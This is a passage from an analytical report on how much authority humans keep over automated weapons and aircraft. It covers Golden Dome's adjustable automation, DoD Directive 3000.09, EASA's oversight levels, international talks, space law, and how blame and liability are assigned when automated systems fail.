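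A similar argument applies to close air combat, where the chance to fire a gun at a crossing jet may last only a fraction of a second. If the pilot must consent to each shot, the attacking aircraft will miss nearly all of these chances. Supporters can also argue that a system that is always automatic in combat never surprises its crew with a handover.

How much a person can decide depends on what each approval covers as well as on speed. In the earlier boost-phase example, cutting the machine's response from a second to a few milliseconds would add only about 1% to the interceptor's reach. The time a person takes to decide reduces that reach far more, and the problem grows with the number of missiles. If a prepared crew had 40 seconds and took ten seconds over each missile, it could approve shots at four. An attack with 100 missiles would need 25 such crews, and they would have to avoid picking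 the same targets. But one approval to defend against the whole attack could take about as long as approving a single shot. The software would then match interceptors to missiles, much as drones fill in the details of a play.

### Golden Dome's adjustable automation

Golden Dome is meant to cover the whole range from human approval to full automation. At a conference on 14 September 2026, its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the system could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated.

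Gopalaswamy and Dant, who quote these remarks, support the programme and accept that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks during a hypersonic attack. They object that Guetlein described a slider without establishing who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and on what evidence, which engagements the machine may and may not take on, and what it should do if a track could be either a launch or debris. They regard these as questions of authority as much as engineering, and say nuclear command has settled similar questions through doctrine and law.

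Guetlein had partly answered the first question a month earlier. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting to let "the warfighter" select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated". That sounds like delegation, because a person chooses the setting. His September remark would also fit adaptive automation, in which the setting changes with the threat. Even if he meant delegation, "the warfighter" could be a watch officer or a four-star commander, and neither remark specifies what that person must see before changing the setting.

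Rules about what a weapon must not shoot at matter most when it is fully automated. China alone launches rockets into orbit more than once a week on average, and early in its flight a space launch can look like a missile. An automatic defence has to leave such rockets alone, including any that carry astronauts. An instruction to automate the defence fully is therefore incomplete until somebody lists what it may not shoot at.

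Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance and practicing them long before anyone needs them. Their model is Israel's automatic missile warning system, whose rules people have practiced during thousands of real launches. Golden Dome will have nothing like that experience, so its operators would have to practice mostly on simulated attacks.

They also want the government to buy the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces, and to have a neutral contractor integrate it with other suppliers' equipment. They argue that a single supplier would become a weak point and gain leverage over the government. The precaution is sensible, but it would also create work for the integration contractors that they say are waiting for it.

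### What exists so far

Golden Dome has two planned stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would connect mostly existing systems to stop an attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on national leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could amount to the existing interceptors in Alaska, some additional batteries and protection for a few important sites.

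Golden Dome may never include interceptors in orbit. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reported in May that Guetlein, who leads the program, would include them only if they were affordable. In August he said that all the competing companies looked set to pass the first of four tests, though he had not yet seen the results. By 30 November, officials had dropped three companies from the work on software to control the orbiting weapons and two from the work on launching an interceptor from a spacecraft, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

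The command system is further along. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026) quotes Guetlein describing it as a "glue layer" on top of existing, separate command systems. The first large tests checked its software and its links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, said in November that the system had "passed with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are scarce, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has rehearsed a change in the amount of automation.

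These tests weaken Gopalaswamy and Dant's complaint that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but "has not yet bought the decision", because it has at least bought and tested software that connects the two. But such software can work perfectly before anyone has decided when it may fire without human approval.

Funding could still determine how much of this gets built. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that meets the president's full order. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and IBTimes UK expects them to scrutinise the programme (*Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade*, 2026). If only the first stage is built, the argument for full automation weakens, because a rogue state would probably launch few enough missiles for a crew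 to consider each one.

### Trusting the trigger

Adaptive automation needs a trigger that works when the sensors are wrong. If the data that indicate an attack also reduce human control, one false reading both produces a false target and removes the person who might have questioned it. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. A rule that switched to full automation after several reported launches in quick succession could have bypassed him.

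Supporters of delegation would let a person like Petrov change the setting. This adds a second judgement, but it helps only if the person has evidence that didn't come from the machine. It also makes the people who can change the setting a target. A strike on national leaders, which Golden Dome's first stage is meant to stop, might kill them, so their authority has to pass within seconds to a clearly identified successor.

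Near-complete autonomy doesn't avoid the problem of a trigger. A system left automatic all year will also act on peacetime alarms, most of which are false. If it becomes automatic only in wartime, someone or something has to recognise that the war has started. A fixed division of authority needs no trigger, but it applies the same procedure to a single doubtful track and a mass attack.

### Taking authority back

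A commander who switches Golden Dome from automatic to human approval in the middle of an attack takes over a half-finished plan. Suppose the software has assigned 60 interceptors to 60 missiles and fired 20 of the interceptors. The commander can't review the other 40 in the time left, and holding them back may let their assigned missiles through. It would be more useful if the commander could stop new firing at one launch area, or prevent firing on one doubtful track, while the rest of the defence continues.

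The setting also has to be lowered when the attack ends. People who have just survived an attack may be slow to do this, leaving the system to apply wartime rules to ordinary traffic. A time limit could return the system to human approval after, say, ten minutes unless a commander renews the setting. But if the crew were dead or cut off, the system would then wait for human approval while missiles were still arriving. Letting a second headquarters renew the setting would reduce that risk, as long as it had its own view of the attack.

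### Writing rules in calm

Supporters of rules written beforehand can point to Langley, an air base in Virginia, where drones flew overhead on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that the base detected the drones but couldn't determine their purpose, and that nobody had the authority to act. Faster software wouldn't have helped, because there was already plenty of time.

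Critics can reply that people write rules with the last emergency in mind. The US Navy's permission to fire first was a reasonable response to the attack on the Stark, but the following year it gave the captain of the Vincennes one more reason to fire at what turned out to be an airliner. Rehearsal can expose a bad rule only if the exercise includes something the rule's writers didn't expect. Patriot crews rehearsed before the Iraq war, but with too little attention to false alarms. A useful exercise for Golden Dome would combine a space launch, a faulty satellite and a headquarters that doesn't respond in the same simulated attack, without warning the crew.

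Some rules are easier than others to settle in peacetime. For example, a government can agree not to fire automatically at an announced launch from a known space centre, and can check the notice against the rocket's launch time, location and path. An enemy could disguise a missile with a false announcement. The rule could limit that danger by exempting only one rocket at a time, so that if several rose together, none would be exempt and a person would decide how to respond.

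## Who is answerable, and what do the rules require?

Someone has to answer for what an automated machine does, no matter who sets its level of automation. In US civil aviation, that person is the pilot in command, whom 14 CFR 91.3 makes "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as necessary, but must explain the decision in writing if the regulator asks. This rule is harder on a pilot who has handed most decisions to software than on one who makes them.

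### Delegating authority

Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State University, criticised this arrangement at a conference in 2026. She argued that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome", according to Aerospace America. Even a remote pilot remains legally responsible, however much of the flight is automated. Yet designers let the software fly in its own way and expect the pilot to catch its mistakes, which people do badly. Most such software can't detect that it is reaching its limits and signal that it needs help.

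Pritchett would give automation the dull work, such as routine radio calls and system checks, and leave pilots to fly the aircraft. She also wants it to announce its plans, as one pilot tells another that he will slow down if they meet turbulence. This would give the pilot more of the knowledge that responsibility requires, but it wouldn't help if the explanation came too late to act on.

Blanks, Cook and colleagues use these words differently in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM. In their usage, automation can hold both authority and responsibility, with responsibility meaning the duty to carry a task through. Only people and organisations can hold *accountability*, the obligation to answer for an action. Pritchett's "responsibility" is close to their "accountability", so the two positions are more alike than they sound.

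The white paper places more responsibility on the *operator*, which in aviation law means the organisation that runs the flight, such as an airline. An airline that sends an engine to an outside workshop still answers for the repair. Blanks and colleagues think it should likewise answer for decisions made by software it bought and configured. In return, the manufacturer would have to define the software's limits, and the airline would need to see how the software decides and be able to adjust it.

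An airline can't check a neural network against a manual the way it can inspect a repaired engine. The contributors, who include people from the drone-delivery company Wing and from Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, leave open how much accountability the manufacturer bears and exclude legal liability.

Blanks and colleagues also separate control of the aircraft from command of the flight. Software can take over control, but US law lets only the pilot in command, not the airline, decide to break a rule in an emergency. They suggest an airline could write some of these exceptions beforehand and ask the regulator to approve them. For example, an air taxi with smoke in the cabin might have standing permission to land on a closed runway. This would work for the fires its designers foresaw, but not if the runway was closed because a truck was parked on it.

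### Europe's levels of human oversight

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much authority its user keeps. The table paraphrases the levels in its 2024 guidance.

| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full |
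| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, with the user as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

At level 3A, a person is on the loop only if the software alerts them early enough, and Pritchett finds that most current designs lack this capability. EASA's 2024 guidance covers only levels 1 and 2, so it gives developers no route to approval for either form of level 3.

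EASA has been just as cautious about removing people from the cockpit. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other rested. In a study for EASA completed in 2025, researchers led by the Dutch centre NLR could not sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits. The lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated unnoticed, and would have no colleague to catch mistakes. A resting pilot woken by an alarm may also need several minutes to think clearly.

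The study did not measure how many more accidents the change would cause. It put the burden of proof on supporters of the change, who couldn't meet it. A second pilot does not guarantee safety, as the two co-pilots of Air France 447 showed, but one pilot can take over if the other passes out. Letting one rest would also make Pritchett's problem worse, because the captain could be legally in command while asleep.

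### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US military policy focuses on the use of force rather than on flying. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop for every shot. It also sets out how to approve autonomous weapons, defined as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

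The directive's main distinction is who selects the target:

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The software may find and track them, rank them and choose when to fire.
- An *autonomous* weapon selects targets by itself.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but a person can step in and stop an attack.

A drone that fires at an aircraft its operator has chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the software times the shot. The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of four enemy fighters, and let the weapon attack all of them. Every fighter of a certain type would not count as a specific target group.

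Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief at the first and the acquisition chief at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get more instructions. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review if it goes beyond what they approved. This rule could affect jets whose mission software the Air Force plans to replace.

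Several kinds of weapon are exempt. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at equipment rather than people. Similar systems that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The last category could include the jammer in the earlier missile example.

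An automatic shot at the incoming missile would probably fit the exemption for fast attacks. A return shot at the aircraft that launched it fits less well, because it strikes the attacker instead of intercepting the attack, and the aircraft probably has a crew. Golden Dome is also a doubtful case, because the exemption is for "local defense" and the system's interceptors would orbit above other countries.

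The exemption for weapons defending against fast attacks assumes that an operator can stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but an operator is less likely to manage this when the attack is shorter. The Patriot battery that destroyed the Tornado would probably have qualified for the exemption, because it was a supervised system defending itself against what its software classed as a missile. The directive would then not have required senior officials to examine the broad criteria behind that mistake.

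There is still a good case for the exemption. Navies and armies have used such defences for decades, missiles carry no crew, and exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and the harm comes when the software misidentifies something else as that target.

The 2023 version also dropped a useful sentence from the 2012 directive, which said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. Designers now have to infer this rule from the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

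The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the 2026 defence act, requires the defence secretary to give notice of such waivers. Otherwise, outsiders know little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) calls the department "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons it has reviewed.

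### "Always in the loop"

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes a prediction in its chapter on the future that "human in the loop" systems will give way to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the document, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

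A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine could both be accurate, since the doctrine describes a possible future rather than current practice. The official's assurance covers only "critical" decisions, and the official did not explain which decisions those are.

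NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes another official's statement that under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In the usual sense of the phrase, that is wrong, because the directive allows weapons that need no further approval once someone has activated them. The official may have meant that a person is always involved at some stage, even if only to switch the weapon on, but that leaves it largely unclear who decides on a particular shot.

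The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. So commanders could have to answer for an attack that AI started and they were only monitoring. Pritchett's objection would apply to such attacks too.

### The missing revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. It could have issued a new one privately, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

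The memorandum contains few clues about the revision. It requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop would meet that definition even if the person approved none of its actions.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could endanger American troops and their allies, especially if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The two Patriot shootings lend his warning some support, because they killed an allied crew and an American pilot. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role into law.

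The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted such a law. The draft, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add detail. Operators would need to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to supply adequate monitoring data and record how it chose its targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

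Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it may not cover software that just proposes targets, even if officers approve nearly everything it proposes. The House committee's version of the bill would address this gap by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system.

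Better rules also need people to apply them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project once it was in use. Monitoring is how a force would learn that a weapon had stopped working as intended, though not all the projects were weapons and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

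Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving quickly to use more such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to start operating a new four-star command for uncrewed forces by October 2027.

### Britain and the UN talks

British policy is worded differently but is similarly flexible. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 government paper, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Britain thus excludes a class of weapons, while the US directive sets up a procedure for approving them. How much this difference matters depends on what each government considers appropriate, which neither has clearly defined.

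The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international rules on autonomous weapons, or a ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons that kill people "morally repugnant". Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Their draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restrict the others, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate.

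The experts' mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. In 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution about these weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. A treaty without those two countries would leave out much of the technology it was meant to restrict.

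Even a successful treaty might do little to change the defences of a single jet. The draft relies on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and most governments would probably accept that a system firing at incoming missiles meets this standard. The treaty would matter more for drones that search an area and choose people or vehicles to attack.

### Who supervises a satellite company?

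Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, even when a private company carries them out. The appropriate state must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of the company's activities. If software on a Starlink satellite makes a bad manoeuvre, the United States is answerable to other countries for it, even if no American official foresaw it.

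US regulators carry out this supervision by licensing the fleet, attaching conditions and receiving reports, such as SpaceX's half-yearly count of its manoeuvres. This is different from being on the loop. No official could watch a manoeuvre every 76 seconds, and the treaty doesn't require it. But "continuing" supervision must mean more than issuing a licence once. A government that approved automatic avoidance and never looked at the results could hardly claim to be supervising it, though the treaty leaves the details to each state.

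Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage it causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. But if one satellite damages another in orbit, the launching state pays only if the state or someone it is responsible for was at fault, and the convention does not define fault.

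Fault would be hard to assign if two automated satellites dodged into each other, because both might have followed their own rules. The shared board in the Starling experiment could help, because an operator that had claimed responsibility for a conjunction and then failed to move would be much easier to fault than one that had never agreed to do anything.

### Blaming someone who could not act

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person beside an automated system a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers.

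A supervisor deserves blame for failing to intervene only if he or she had time to act and enough information to see that action was needed. The table applies this test to earlier cases and to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman.

| Person | Time to act? | Information? | Who else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air captain | Several minutes | Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual | Boeing and the maintenance staff |
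| Patriot crew facing the Tornado | About a minute | No independent evidence | Those who set the criteria, trained the crew and sent them without full communications |
| Captain of the Vincennes | Nearly four minutes | The correct height was on a nearby display | Crew members who reported a descent |
| Uber's test driver | Enough, had she been watching | She could see the road | Uber, which designed and oversaw her job |
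| Pilot busy with three drones when a veto on a fourth expires | No | No | Whoever assigned the drones and chose the veto |

By this test, it would be unfair to blame the last pilot, and mostly unfair to blame the Patriot crew. The captain of the Vincennes deserves some blame, because he could have told someone to check the display. The Uber driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. US investigators named her inattention as the main cause but also criticised Uber's weak oversight. It is fair to blame her, but not her alone, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works.

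A person can also be to blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he chose to drink. Likewise, a commander who insists on supervising eight drones, knowing he can manage only three, can't excuse himself by saying he was busy. A junior operator who takes on eight drones under orders has a far better excuse.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to blame anyone for what a truly autonomous weapon does. The programmer couldn't predict what it would do, the commander didn't choose the victim, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. One reply is that the commander chose to use the weapon and so accepted the risk. This is convincing if the commander knew roughly how often the weapon made mistakes and was free to refuse it, but much less so if a software update had changed the error rate and nobody had told the commander.

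The information behind a strike can also be wrong long before the attack. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school. According to NOTUS, it had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. If so, an officer who approved the strike might have had hours to think and still had no reason to doubt the label. Investigators would need to look at whoever was responsible for keeping the data current and at whether anyone had a duty to recheck them.

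### What shared liability would change

In civil aviation, responsibility already extends beyond the person at the controls. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company, including three managers, of negligent homicide. Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and divides responsibility in advance. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how an approved car drives while its self-driving system is on, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator for its driving. If the car signals the person to take over, the person becomes responsible again only after a transition period. A similar aviation law might make the pilot answerable for a failure only once, say, ten seconds had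 passed after a clear alert. The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to build software that detects when it is reaching its limits.

The way liability is split affects whether the manufacturer has a financial reason to reduce a risk. Suppose a software fault has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident, an expected loss of $2 million a year. A better alert would halve the risk, saving $1 million, and cost the manufacturer $600,000. If the airline bears all the liability, the manufacturer gains nothing directly by adding the alert. If they split it equally, the manufacturer saves only $500,000, so its share has to exceed 60% before the alert is worth paying for. The airline could offer to pay part of the cost, but only if it knew about the fault.

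Too much liability could discourage manufacturers from offering a system like Auto GCAS, which saves far more people than it endangers. It could also make engineers and pilots less willing to admit mistakes. For that reason, international rules keep accident investigation separate from deciding blame. Paying victims without proof that anyone was careless, and punishing only recklessness or concealment, would avoid some of this harm.

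In war, the makers of a defective weapon may face much less pressure from the courts. Families of people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the US government and companies that built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

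That leaves the military to find its own mistakes, which it can do only with good evidence. The records described in the Senate committee's draft would show what data the weapon used to choose its target. They should also show what the operator could see and how many seconds were left to act. Investigators reconstructed the Vincennes disaster from the ship's tapes, which contradicted the crew's memories. Without such records, investigators might be unable to tell whether a supervisor ignored a clear warning or never received it.
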